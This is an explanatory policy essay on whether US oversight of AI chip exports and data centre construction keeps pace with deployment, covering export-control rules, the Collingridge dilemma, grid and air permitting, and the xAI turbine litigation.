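# The risks of deploying AI computing power faster than it can be overseen

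## AI chips, data centres and the claim that oversight falls behind

The United States and its partners are rapidly building AI data centres and exporting AI chips, and critics argue that the government bodies meant to oversee this equipment cannot keep up. In *U.S. AI Statecraft*, a paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Chavez (2025) argues that even if officials license every shipment, there can be too many chips to check what happens to them afterwards. He calls one result "drift". For example, a data centre operator in the Gulf might start with 100,000 licensed chips, then add a few thousand more, then extra power and cooling, then another building on the same campus. Each change is small and looks compliant, and none triggers a new review. After several rounds, no American official has assessed the site as it now stands.

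That example is hypothetical, but other critics point to a real agency, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which controls exports of sensitive technology. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, judged that BIS "cannot keep pace with the scale of the challenge alone" (CNAS, 2025). Senator Elizabeth Warren went further in a July letter, writing that the agency's activities "appear to have ground to a halt" (Senate Banking Committee, 2026).

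### Chips and the buildings that hold them

An AI chip is a processor built for training and running large AI models, such as Nvidia's H100 or GB300. Most AI chips descend from graphics processing units (GPUs), which were first designed to draw images on screens. Researchers turned to GPUs for neural networks in about 2010–2012. During training, the chips perform vast numbers of arithmetic operations on data to set the model's weights, the numbers that make up the finished model. Running one copy of the model afterwards takes far less computing power, though many copies may run at once. This computing power is usually called compute, and people measure it in chips, operations or the megawatts a data centre draws.

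The most capable models need large numbers of chips working as one system. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) describes installations of tens of thousands of chips, housed in large data centres with fast networking, cooling and a large power supply. Very few companies make the hardware. The paper puts Nvidia's share of the market for data-centre GPUs at over 90 per cent. Nvidia designs its chips, while the Taiwanese firm TSMC manufactures most of the world's advanced AI chips. TSMC depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds.

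Once chips leave the factory, one company may own them, another may own the building that houses them, and a third may operate the cloud service that runs on them. Most users rent time on the chips over a network, which is called remote access. In the UAE, Microsoft runs its own cloud inside data centres that belong to G42, an Emirati AI firm aligned with the government. In Saudi Arabia, the state-owned company HUMAIN expects to own and operate the chips it buys from Nvidia, without an American operator. Chavez argues that these arrangements carry different risks, because trouble is harder to spot the less involved American firms are in running the machines day to day.

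Governments that want some control over AI have good reason to focus on chips. Data and algorithms are information, so once someone publishes them, anyone can copy them at almost no cost. Sastry and colleagues recall that the US government tried and failed in the 1970s to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm. A chip is a physical object that can do only so much work per second, so one user's job displaces another's, and whoever holds the chip can cut a user off by disconnecting it. Officials can count chips and measure what each one can do. A large data centre is also hard to hide, though an owner could put one underground or inside another industrial plant, and satellite images can't show which models it runs. Because so few firms supply the hardware, rules for a handful of companies reach nearly the whole market.

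However, one of these advantages, the power to exclude users, passes to whoever holds the chip. Even a government with complete control over a sale may therefore have very little control over the chip after delivery. Chavez judges that licence conditions give "relatively limited ongoing control and visibility" over a foreign site. Model weights are even harder to control because they are information, and anyone who copies them can run the model.

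### What export controls do

Export controls let a government block or set conditions on sales of sensitive goods to some foreign buyers while legitimate trade continues. Many of these goods are "dual-use", meaning they have civilian and military applications. The United States restricts AI chips because they could help China develop military systems. GAO's *Export Controls* (2025), a report by the audit office of Congress, describes how BIS runs the system. A company that wants to ship a controlled item applies for an export licence, which is government permission to send it to a given buyer. BIS reviews the application with the Departments of Defense, Energy and State, which each make a recommendation, and disagreements are escalated through a dispute process. Much depends on the buyer's country. The rules sort countries into Country Groups, including A:5 for the most trusted states and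 D:5 for those under a US arms embargo, such as China. BIS also checks on foreign buyers before and after shipment to guard against diversion, which is the passing of a controlled item to a buyer, place or use that its export terms forbid. It maintains the Entity List of foreign parties it considers a security risk, and its agents investigate suspected violations.

### The argument, premise by premise

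The critics' argument has four premises and a conclusion, and different evidence would count against each.

| Step in the argument | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| Deployment of AI chips is growing fast. | Deliveries and running megawatts level off, or most announced sites never switch on. |
| The work of oversight grows with deployment. | Orders go to a few well-known operators, and the hours of checking per chip fall as volumes rise. |
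| The capacity for oversight grows more slowly, or shrinks. | Staff, budgets and tools rise in step with the workload, or companies and allied governments reliably do part of the checking. |
| Installed hardware and copied knowledge are hard to recall. | A government withdraws its permission from a running foreign site, and the chips stop work or come home at a tolerable cost. |
| So unreviewed risk accumulates. | Inspectors examine a fair sample of sites and find nearly all the chips in the right place, doing permitted work. |

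Few people dispute that deployment is growing, but it is growing unevenly, and some analysts worry that it is growing too slowly. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) found that Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres together appear to hold less computing power than one Amazon–Anthropic cluster in Indiana. It also found that Australia, Italy and South Korea have no major publicly known concentration of working AI chips.

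It is much less clear whether the work of oversight grows in proportion to the number of chips. Chavez expects monitoring and audit workloads to rise dramatically once hundreds of thousands of chips go abroad each year. But reviewing a licence for 50,000 chips to one operator is surely not fifty times the work of reviewing one for 1,000. The work that does grow with the number of chips is mostly physical: counting chips in their racks and tracing missing ones.

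A bigger budget does not by itself ensure more capacity for oversight. The US Government Accountability Office found that funding for the Bureau of Industry and Security roughly doubled between fiscal years 2013 and 2024, while the number of posts in the branch that handles licensing went from 217 to 218.

Scarce oversight capacity also does not necessarily let risk accumulate. Where the law requires a licence, an overworked agency delays exports, because chips cannot leave until it approves them. Bloomberg's *Trump's AI Chip Export Push Stymied by Bureaucratic Bottleneck* (2026) reported in April that licensing delays and staff losses were threatening the president's goal of selling more AI chips abroad. TTNews' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*, a reprint of the story, put the backlog in the billions of dollars. This is direct evidence that weak oversight slowed deployment,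 not that deployment outran oversight, as critics fear. For weak capacity to create unreviewed risk, either chips must move without a licence or the agency must be neglecting work outside licensing, such as inspections, investigations and additions to the Entity List. A backlog could still do harm indirectly if it tempts officials to rush approvals or drop the licence requirement.

Recall is most obviously difficult for knowledge, because nobody can retrieve model weights from a thief who has copied them. Washington can revoke an export licence for hardware, but as Chavez points out, revocation can be politically difficult and financially expensive, and it comes only after the damage is done. Chips do age, so an operator cut off from new ones would gradually fall behind, which gives the supplier some leverage.

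The conclusion is the hardest step to test because it concerns risks that nobody has reviewed. The absence of known violations therefore supports the critics and their opponents about equally.

### Three situations that people call lag

Regulatory lag is the time between when a practice becomes significant and when a rule covering it is in force and enforced. In disputes over AI chips, people apply the idea to three situations with different causes.

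In the simplest case, oversight falls behind because no rule exists. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had long controlled the physical shipment of AI chips to China, but a Chinese company could rent the same chips in a data centre elsewhere. In November 2026, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced a rule to close that route ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's briefing, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule took effect on 19 November and requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" compute to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a D:5 country.

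An agency may also lack the means to enforce a rule that already exists. CNAS complains that an understaffed BIS investigates and punishes violations after the fact, when it should be uncovering known smuggling methods in advance. More staff and better tools would help here, but a new rule would not.

The government may also relax a rule on purpose. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for licences to sell Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China. In July, a final rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) moved the UAE into Country Group A:5. These decisions may be unwise, but they were policy choices rather than the result of slowness, and an agency with twice the staff would still have carried them out.

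Critics often group different causes of weak oversight together. The Senate Banking Committee's copy of the Warren letter lists lost staff and slow licensing alongside the easing of controls on the UAE and the suspension of a rule on companies partly owned by firms on the Entity List, treating them all as signs that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is failing. Some of the letter's evidence could fit more than one cause. Warren notes that BIS had made no additions to the Entity List since October 2025, which suggests a staff shortage, but she also cites reports that BIS declined to add more than 100 companies already flagged as security risks. If those reports are right, at least part of the standstill was deliberate.

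The AI Diffusion Rule shows how hard it can be to tell whether a gap in oversight comes from delay or from choice. This Biden-era regulation divided the world into tiers and limited how much AI computing power most countries could buy. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime. Nine months later the rule had still not been formally rescinded, and the law firm Morgan Lewis, in *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026), described it as being in "regulatory purgatory". At that point an observer could fairly have attributed the lack of a replacement to delay. But in July 2026, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026), the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that the administration no longer intended to replace the rule and would focus on other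 rulemaking.

### The Collingridge dilemma and the pacing problem

The idea that control comes too late is much older than AI chips. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology and society, gave the classic statement of it in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. To avoid a technology's harms, people must know about them while they can still change the technology. Early on, change is easy, but nobody knows enough to justify it. Yet "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Croy, 1996, *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*). Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908 its design and use would have been easy to change, but nobody could have foreseen air pollution or the problems with leaded petrol. By the time people understood these problems, other technologies had developed around the car, and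 changing it meant changing them as well.

Collingridge thought better forecasting was hopeless and favoured decisions whose mistakes people can find quickly and undo cheaply. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, complain that later writers cite the dilemma but neglect his remedies, which include keeping several options open, limiting entrenchment and avoiding the drawbacks of large scale. A system of many small units is easier to correct than one with a few huge units that need specialised, expensive infrastructure. By that standard, a gigawatt AI campus is among the hardest civilian investments to correct.

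The dilemma fits AI chips only in part. It describes well how hard they are to recall, but it also assumes that a technology's harms are hard to foresee early on, and officials foresaw diversion to a military rival from the start. Croy adds that staying correctable costs money, and that early in a technology's life nobody can measure how much correctability is worth paying for. He thinks a less flexible course can be equally reasonable, or more so, when time is short, as in the race to the moon. Those who see AI as a race with China would say the same of data centres.

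Legal scholars call a related idea the "pacing problem". *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011) collects essays on it. Andrew Askland's introduction explains that lawmakers write a rule for a technology as it exists at one moment, and the technology then changes until the rule no longer fits. An export rule that defines controlled chips by their performance has this weakness, since designers can build chips that fall just below the threshold. The writer Larry Downes, who rather welcomed the difference in pace, had put the idea more bluntly in 2009: "technology changes exponentially, but social, economic, and legal systems change incrementally".

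Thierer (2018), in *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism*, accepts that oversight falls behind technology but objects to the usual remedy of regulating early, before harms appear. He complains that advocates of early control seldom say exactly what they would do, and argues that societies have generally adapted to new technology by muddling through. He also rejects the idea that technology advances on its own while governments only watch. This point is especially relevant to AI chips, because the US government promotes their export and can refuse a licence for any shipment that needs one, so it partly controls the pace that it is accused of failing to match.

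The main objection to early rules follows from Collingridge's own premise. If nobody knows enough at the start, the first rule will often be wrong. The AI Diffusion Rule is the obvious candidate for such a mistake. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, praised the rule's technical ingenuity but warned that it would leave NATO allies such as Poland and the Baltic states feeling bitterly slighted. The government never enforced the rule, so there is no record of whether its benefits would have outweighed that resentment.

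Waiting to impose controls also has a drawback, because chips can be diverted in the meantime. The November 2026 rule added licence requirements for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exclusion for some American-owned buyers. Morrison Foerster reports that BIS gave the risk of diversion as its reason. The rule is much narrower than one covering most of the world, and may well be better for that. But it applies only from November 2026 onwards, so it does not cover chips that had already left these countries for forbidden buyers.

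## How data centres are built quickly and what local review they pass

The critics' first premise, that deployment is growing fast, is the easiest to check. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper, estimates that the largest American technology companies will spend about $670 billion on AI data centres this year, or 2 per cent of US GDP. Worldwide, companies and governments will spend almost $1 trillion.

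In January 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the world's AI chips had the combined computing power of more than 15 million Nvidia H100s, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. Running them takes over 10 gigawatts, roughly twice what New York City uses. Emberson fitted a trend to quarterly chip sales since 2022 in *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds*, and found that capacity grows 3.3-fold a year. Epoch AI estimates that the total tripled in 2025, slightly below that trend. These estimates are based on sales, so they may include chips in storage waiting for electricity.

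Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Having fewer owners to watch should make oversight easier, although each may rent its chips to thousands of customers.

In 2025 the United States had about 75 per cent of the most advanced AI compute, China 14 per cent and the European Union less than 5 per cent. A chip that stays in the United States needs no export licence. So the main official checks on most of the world's AI compute before it starts running are those any large industrial site faces, on planning, air quality and grid connection.

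### From site to running chips

OpenAI's Stargate data centre in Abilene, Texas, shows how quickly a company can build with few obstacles. A developer first needs land and permission to build on it. Little information about this stage is public, and developers often leave it to contractors. American developers can choose sites in states with quick approval procedures, often far from large cities.

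Builders then need permits for the power supply. The Abilene project, which uses gas turbines for some of its first phase, applied to install them and received an initial permit within two weeks. Some builders start construction while regulators are still reviewing the air permit. The builders of the Amazon–Anthropic cluster in Indiana did this and had nearly 500 megawatts running within eighteen months.

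Getting electricity is usually the slowest part of building a data centre. Most operators want a grid connection, and a large site outside a city often needs new transmission lines. Phillips-Robins and colleagues report that connecting a new power source to the US grid took five years on average in 2023, up from less than two years in 2000–2007. That figure is for power plants, but a data centre can't connect where the grid has no spare power. Large transformers take more than two years to arrive in North America, and sometimes five.

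Chips are the last part of a data centre to be installed. The Abilene site received its first Nvidia chips in June 2025, and by December it was running an estimated 100,000 of them on more than 200 megawatts. Phillips-Robins and colleagues count thirteen months to the first 147 megawatts, though they also cite an Epoch AI estimate of sixteen months from the start of construction. Also in June 2025, the European Commission received 76 non-binding expressions of interest in its "AI Gigafactories" plan for up to five sites with about 100,000 chips each. A year later, construction had not started on any of these sites.

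Operators spend most of the money late because the chips arrive last. Bank of America estimates that IT equipment makes up about 80 per cent of a data centre's capital cost. A government that objects during construction therefore puts roughly a fifth of the investment at risk, unless the operator has already committed to buying the chips. Once the chips are installed, an objection puts nearly all of it at risk. Construction takes a year or two, and in Collingridge's terms a mistake is still fairly cheap to correct during that time.

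### What a year's delay costs

Phillips-Robins and colleagues built a financial model to find out what makes a country attractive to data centre builders. It compares the same hypothetical 100-megawatt site with Nvidia GB200 chips in ten countries: Australia, Canada, Finland, France, Germany, India, South Korea, the UAE, the United Kingdom and the United States. For each country, they estimated the cost of equipment, construction, electricity, staff and taxes, and the time to power, which is the time from a data centre's approval until its first chips are running.

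They then projected twelve years of income, assuming that the operator rents out each chip for about $10 an hour at first and for less as newer models appear, keeps the chips busy 70 per cent of the time, and replaces them every four years. The projection includes a value for the business at the end of the twelve years and discounts future money at about 6 per cent a year after inflation. Each country's result is the average of two cases, one in which the site burns gas until its grid connection is ready and one in which it waits for the grid.

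The American site is worth about $10 billion over its life. The table shows how much of that value the owner would lose under different changes.

| Change to the American site | Loss in value |
|---|---|
| Opening a year late | about $550 million |
| Electricity prices double | $441 million |
| Typical state tax incentives end | $338 million |
| Electricity prices rise by half | $221 million |
| Opening three months late | about $178 million |
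| A 20 per cent tariff on servers assembled in Taiwan, with buyers bearing 60 per cent of it | $172 million |
| Gas turbines cost twice as much | $168 million |
| Equipment costs are no longer deductible from tax at once | $61 million |

The loss is only $550 million, even though the site earns nearly $200 million a month at full capacity, because a delay postpones both the income and the bill for the chips. Discounting alone accounts for a loss of about this size. At a rate of 6% a year, $10 billion that arrives a year late is worth about $9.43 billion, a loss of $570 million.

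The finding depends heavily on how profitable these sites turn out to be. The authors report that 5 per cent more revenue raises a site's value by about 8.5 per cent. If the same ratio holds for decreases, revenue only 12 per cent below their forecast would make a year's delay no more costly than doubled electricity prices. On the other hand, the authors value compute at its market rent, which leaves out what an AI company gains by training a better model before its rivals do. That gain could be worth much more.

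The estimated time to power is 22 months in the UAE, 24 in the United States, 34 in the United Kingdom, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. These differences largely determine the ranking. The UAE ranks first, about 3.5 per cent ahead of the United States in second place. A year's delay would drop the United States to fifth, behind the UAE, Finland, Canada and India. The baseline excludes the effects of the war in which Iran struck data centres in the Gulf. If a long war delayed construction by a year and raised building and insurance costs, the UAE would fall to sixth.

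The timelines are rough estimates. For the United States, the authors took 20 projects from an Epoch AI database and found an average of 13 months with on-site power and 25 months with grid power. They raised these figures to 18 and 30 months, which average 24, partly because the database may favour unusually fast projects. For other countries, they had fewer examples and relied more on judgement, and they describe their confidence as moderate to low.

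The timelines also leave out land permits and planning before construction, so the model is good evidence that delay is expensive but can't show how much delay planning officials cause. The paper attributes Germany's position to its congested grid.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues write that the need is "not for an overall acceleration in the AI buildout" but for democracies to stay ahead of authoritarian states. It is doubtful that their proposals would achieve this without also speeding up the overall buildout. If chips are the scarce input, faster permits in France or Australia would mostly attract chips that would otherwise go elsewhere. But they also quote Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, who says that his company's biggest problem is power. If that is true of the industry as a whole, faster grid connections would increase total computing power as well as change where it is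 located.

### Gas turbines and the xAI dispute

When a year's delay would cost more than a doubling of electricity prices, it makes sense to pay extra for earlier power. Many builders therefore generate their own, usually with gas turbines, which can get a site running a year or more sooner. The energy research firm Cleanview found that the developers of about 30 per cent of planned American data centres expect to use on-site power. Most operators see on-site power as a stopgap, because it costs more than grid power and works poorly for sites that need several gigawatts. Turbines are also scarce, and GE Vernova, one of the largest makers, has sold out through 2028.

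On-site power also changes which officials review the project. The builder no longer has to wait for a grid connection, but it needs an air permit for the turbines. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company (now part of SpaceX), started running turbines before it had a permit.

This account of xAI's data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, comes from *Inside Memphis' fight against xAI*, by the Southern Environmental Law Center (SELC), which represents the project's opponents. xAI announced the data centre, later named Colossus 1, in June 2024 and soon began installing turbines. In August the county health department told SELC it had no permits on file for them. In January 2025 xAI applied for a permit covering 15 turbines. That April, aerial photographs showed 35 on the site, and thermal images showed more than 30 running, although the mayor had said only 15 were.

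In June 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center (SELC) warned xAI that the civil rights organisation NAACP would sue. xAI then removed the turbines that its permit application did not cover, and in July the county approved the other 15. Opponents appealed, but the local pollution board dismissed the appeal as moot in December.

By then xAI had repeated the approach in Mississippi. Two weeks after the county's approval, an affiliate bought a former power plant site in Southaven to supply a second Memphis data centre, Colossus 2. The NAACP says in its complaint that the companies installed 27 turbines there between August and December 2025 without an air permit. *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* (Stan, 2026) reports that Mississippi's environmental regulator had told xAI in July that the turbines were exempt. The regulator classed them as mobile because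 they sat on trailers, and as temporary because each would stay for less than a year.

In January 2026 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) revised its turbine standards and, according to SELC, stated that even portable and temporary turbines need permits. Five days later xAI applied to run 41 turbines at Southaven, and Mississippi approved the application in eight weeks. The NAACP (2026) complained that the state had held a hearing on Election Day, nearly three hours from the people affected.

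In April the NAACP sued over the 27 turbines that it says were still running without a permit, and in May it asked the court to shut them down. A later NAACP filing put the number of unpermitted turbines at 57 by mid-May, according to the news report *Trump admin tries to block Clean Air Act lawsuit*.

The plaintiffs' estimate of the pollution has also grown. *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn’t Harm Our Communities*, published by Earthjustice, the other legal group on the case, says the 27 turbines could emit more than 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, plus up to 180 tons of fine particles and 19 tons of formaldehyde. By October, Earthjustice's *Judge throws out U.S. DOJ attempt to deny communities' day in court* (2026) put the plant's potential at over 5,000 tons of nitrogen oxides. These figures are potential emissions, not measurements. For the earlier Memphis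 site, SELC cites a study based on NASA data that found a 3 per cent rise in nitrogen dioxide after xAI arrived. A before-and-after comparison does not by itself show how much of the rise came from the turbines.

Route Fifty's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk's xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026) reported in June that the Justice Department was intervening on xAI's behalf, arguing that the lawsuit threatened a data centre supporting AI systems that the military needs. Kanu and Wittenberg's *EPA joins DOJ's legal defense of Musk's xAI* (2026) reported that in July the head of the EPA backed the request to end the case, even though his agency had said in January that such turbines need permits.

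On 19 October Judge Debra Brown ruled that the government can't end a citizens' lawsuit on its own authority. *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI* (Moltzen, 2026) reports that the department then filed a claim against the NAACP to establish that it can. On 30 October Brown rejected xAI's motion to dismiss. She accepted that Mississippi had told the company its view, but held that this view did not bind the court and that the plant was not a mobile source. Earthjustice's case updates up to that date show no decision on shutting down the turbines.

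Fines alone would probably not deter a company from doing the same again. The NAACP seeks up to $124,426 a day for each violation. If the court treated each of the 27 turbines as a separate violation, the maximum would be about $3.4 million a day. The turbines can generate at least 495 megawatts. At the rents in the Carnegie model, a data centre of that size would take in roughly $30 million a day. An order to switch off the turbines would cost the company far more than the fines.

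The Clean Air Act already required permits for large sources of pollution, but local regulators read it in a way that let the turbines run. A court rejected that reading about fifteen months after Mississippi's advice. The case is also extreme. Phillips-Robins and colleagues say Colossus 1, where turbines ran before xAI had formal air permits, is unlikely to be representative of other AI data centres.

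### Grid rules and fast-track zones

xAI avoided the wait for a grid connection, which federal officials were trying to shorten. In October 2025 the US energy secretary directed the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which regulates the interstate grid, to consider new rules for connecting users that need more than 20 megawatts, according to the commission.

In December the commission ordered PJM, the mid-Atlantic grid operator, to change its rules for data centres built beside power plants. The law firm BCLP's *FERC Directs PJM to Facilitate Faster Integration of Large Electric Loads* describes the order as an attempt to serve large users while keeping the grid reliable and sparing other customers the cost. Under the old rules, a large data centre would probably have had to wait for every necessary network upgrade. Foley & Lardner's *FERC Opens New Paths for Co-Located Loads in PJM* explains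 that such a data centre can now connect sooner if it accepts service the operator may interrupt.

On 18 June 2026, the commission opened proceedings on the rules of every regional grid operator under its authority, according to National Law Review's *FERC Takes Further Action on Co-Located Load, Behind-the-Meter Generation* (2026). The law firm Linklaters says the orders cover six regions, which had until 17 August to respond, but not utilities elsewhere. That deadline came nearly ten months after the energy secretary's request. On Emberson's trend, the world's AI compute more than doubles in that time.

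Companies are also disputing the terms they are offered. Utility Dive reported in August that Microsoft had objected to data centre agreements in Wisconsin, saying they fail to protect other electricity customers. The developer PowerHouse Hillwood accused an Illinois utility of using its monopoly power to block a project.

Several American allies have set up fast tracks of their own. In the United Kingdom, some electricity providers have waited ten years or more to add power to the grid. The government hopes its AI Growth Zones, which offer cheaper electricity and quicker planning approval, will bring grid connections forward by up to five years. France has identified twelve sites where land permitting is already complete, and four more near power stations where a connection could be almost immediate. Australia promises regulatory priority to data centres that serve its "national interests",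 for example by funding renewable energy or sharing benefits with local communities.

These schemes need not weaken review. France still does the land permitting, but saves time by completing it before a developer arrives. Australia uses speed as a bargaining chip. If a year is worth $550 million to a builder, as the Carnegie model suggests, a government that can save that year can ask for a lot in return. Phillips-Robins and colleagues suggest that governments reserve fast tracks for projects that use clean energy, pay for grid upgrades or reduce their demand when the grid is under strain. Their criteria do not include security, although a government could add it.

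### Does local review lag, or does it hold building back?

The speed of review depends on its type. Air permits have been quick in the places that builders choose. The first permit at Abilene took two weeks, while those at Southaven took eight weeks and those in Memphis about six months. At Southaven and Memphis, both xAI sites, turbines were running before the permit was issued. Grid connections take years, and a company can't connect itself while it waits. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (Cruzes, 2026) argues more broadly that power grids and permitting move far more slowly than companies can add computing capacity.

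Officials cause only part of the wait for a grid connection. Faster paperwork would not speed up the supply of transformers, and companies lengthen the queues by filing speculative and duplicate requests. Industry insiders told Phillips-Robins and colleagues that about two-thirds of data centre power requests disappear when developers have to pay. Grid rules also affect the wait. The Texas grid operator lets power plants connect before all the transmission upgrades are finished and limits their output when lines are full. It connects projects in two to three years, compared with five to seven elsewhere in the country.

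Long waits for a grid connection push builders towards on-site turbines, which face weaker review, so shorter waits might reduce pollution as well as speed up construction. Political opposition could slow construction. Legislators in Virginia, Georgia and Oklahoma have proposed bills to block new data centres, and some members of Congress want a national moratorium. Phillips-Robins and colleagues think the broadest of these efforts are unlikely to succeed, but they expect opposition to keep growing.

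Even a thorough local review would not address most of the critics' concerns. Air regulators measure emissions and grid operators study electrical loads, but neither checks who will use the chips or how well the operator protects model weights. When American chips go abroad, the officials who write and apply export rules are responsible for those questions.

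## How American export rules are written, withdrawn and replaced

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the president the power to regulate exports and directs him to use it mainly through the Commerce Department, where the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes the rules. BIS can put a new rule into force within days, but it left the AI Diffusion Rule in the regulations for a year and a half after announcing that it would not enforce it.

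### From draft to rule

A rule usually begins as a draft inside BIS, which consults the Departments of Defense, Energy and State and, for AI chips, the intelligence agencies. This stage can take about a year, as it did for the AI Diffusion Rule. A significant rule then goes to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, the White House office that reviews regulations.

Most federal agencies must publish a proposal and consider public comments before a rule can become binding. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can skip this stage because the 2018 act lets it change export rules without prior notice and comment, as it noted in *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026). For AI chips, it has mostly used interim final rules, which take effect first and are open to comment afterwards. BIS filed its November 2026 rule for public inspection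 on a Monday, and the rule was in force by Thursday. Companies have until 19 January 2027 to comment, according to Morrison Foerster.

Congress can still strike down a new rule under the Congressional Review Act. The agency must send the rule to both houses and to the head of the Government Accountability Office before it takes effect. Congress then has 60 days to reject it through a special procedure.

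BIS can also issue guidance explaining how it interprets an existing rule. Guidance is the quickest tool, but it cannot add duties that are not in the rule.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does not always write its own rules. In its statement on the November 2026 rule, it described the text as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. This is an unusual thing for an agency to say about its own regulation, and it suggests that BIS did not set the timetable.

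### The rules since October 2022

Morrison Foerster describes the chip controls as expanding "in fits and starts". The table lists the main rules and the largest gaps each left.

| Rule | What it covered | Gap it left | How long the gap stayed open |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Advanced chips and chip-making equipment going to China | Nvidia's H800 chip fell outside the limits | About a year, to October 2023 |
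| | | Chinese firms could still buy high-bandwidth memory | 26 months, to December 2024 |
| | | Chinese firms could rent chips in other countries | 49 months, to November 2026 |
| October 2023 | More chips, more countries, and Chinese-owned companies anywhere | Malaysia and others could buy without a licence | About three years, to November 2026 |
| December 2024 | High-bandwidth memory and more chip-making equipment | Dutch and Japanese firms could still service machines in Chinese chip plants | Still open in early 2025 |
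| January 2025 (foundries) | Checks by contract chip makers on their customers' designs | Designers in restricted countries had several ways to pass the checks | 22 months, to November 2026 |
| January 2025 (AI Diffusion Rule) | Advanced chips going anywhere in the world | BIS never enforced it | 18 months, from May 2025 to November 2026 |
| September 2025 (affiliates) | Companies at least half owned by firms on the Entity List | BIS suspended it in November 2025 | At least 14 months, to January 2027 |
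| November 2026 | Renting by Chinese companies, and five more countries | Chips that smugglers had already moved | No rule can close it |

These periods run from one rule to the next, so they can overstate how long regulators took to respond. For example, Chinese companies may not have rented many chips abroad in 2022.

BIS released the first rule on 7 October 2022. Part of it applied that day, six days before formal publication, according to a briefing on JD Supra. The rule barred sales of the H100 to China, but Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* notes that the related H800 stayed legal until the next round of controls a year later. Nvidia then designed the H20 to comply with the new limits.

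The October 2023 rule also required a licence for sales to companies headquartered in China or another D:5 country, wherever the buyer was located. In April 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule revising and clarifying these controls. In October 2024 BIS began approving trusted foreign data centres in advance, so they could receive chips without a separate licence for each order.

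The delay in controlling exports of high-bandwidth memory, which Chinese AI chips depend on, did more damage than its length suggests because the plans became public early. Rhodium Group reports that Western media described the controls six months before BIS imposed them, which gave Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, ample time to stockpile. Because buyers purchase more when they know a rule is coming, a long public debate can do more harm than an equally long period in which nobody notices the problem.

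In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule for foundries, the factories that make chips to other companies' designs. *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) requires a foundry to presume that an advanced chip falls under the controls unless certain conditions show otherwise.

A year later, BIS relaxed its policy on H200 sales to China but attached conditions. One of them, set out in the Federal Register, limits shipments of each product to China and Macau to half the volume sold for use in the United States.

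### How the AI Diffusion Rule was meant to work

Earlier rules mostly restricted sales to particular countries and companies. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) instead required a licence to export advanced chips to any country, but relaxed the requirement depending on the destination and the amount of compute. It also introduced the first controls on model weights.

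The top tier had 18 foreign members: twelve European countries, Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, South Korea and Taiwan. Companies based there could generally buy without a licence if they certified that they would follow certain conditions. One condition barred them from renting companies from outside the tier enough compute to train the most advanced models. BIS kept its existing strict rules for the bottom tier, which consisted of Macau and the D:5 countries, including China.

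All other countries, including Poland, India and the UAE, were in the middle tier and faced caps. BIS set the caps in "total processing performance", a measure of how much arithmetic chips can do. CSIS converted the main caps into equivalent numbers of Nvidia H100s, and the table uses the same conversion throughout.

| Route into a middle-tier country | Limit | Equivalent in H100s |
|---|---|---|
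| Small orders, with no licence needed | 26.9 million per buyer per year | About 1,700 |
| Ordinary licences | 790 million per country for 2025–2027 as a whole | About 50,000 |
| Ordinary licences, if the country's government gave security assurances | Up to double the country cap | Up to about 100,000 |
| "National" approval for a company's data centres | 633 million per company per country in early 2025, rising to 5.06 billion in 2027 | About 40,000, rising to 320,000 |
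| "Universal" approval, for companies from the top tier or the United States | At most 25 per cent of the company's AI compute outside the top tier and the United States, and 7 per cent in any one country | No fixed number |

American companies with universal approval also had to keep at least half their AI compute in the United States. A separate licence exception let private companies outside the D:5 countries receive chips for development, manufacture or storage, so that the rule would not disrupt supply chains.

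BIS set the caps for nationally approved companies to keep them about twelve months behind the clusters needed for the most advanced models. Those caps grew eightfold in two years, doubling every eight months. Emberson found that the world's AI compute doubles at a similar rate, every seven months, so BIS had built the pace of compute growth into this part of the rule.

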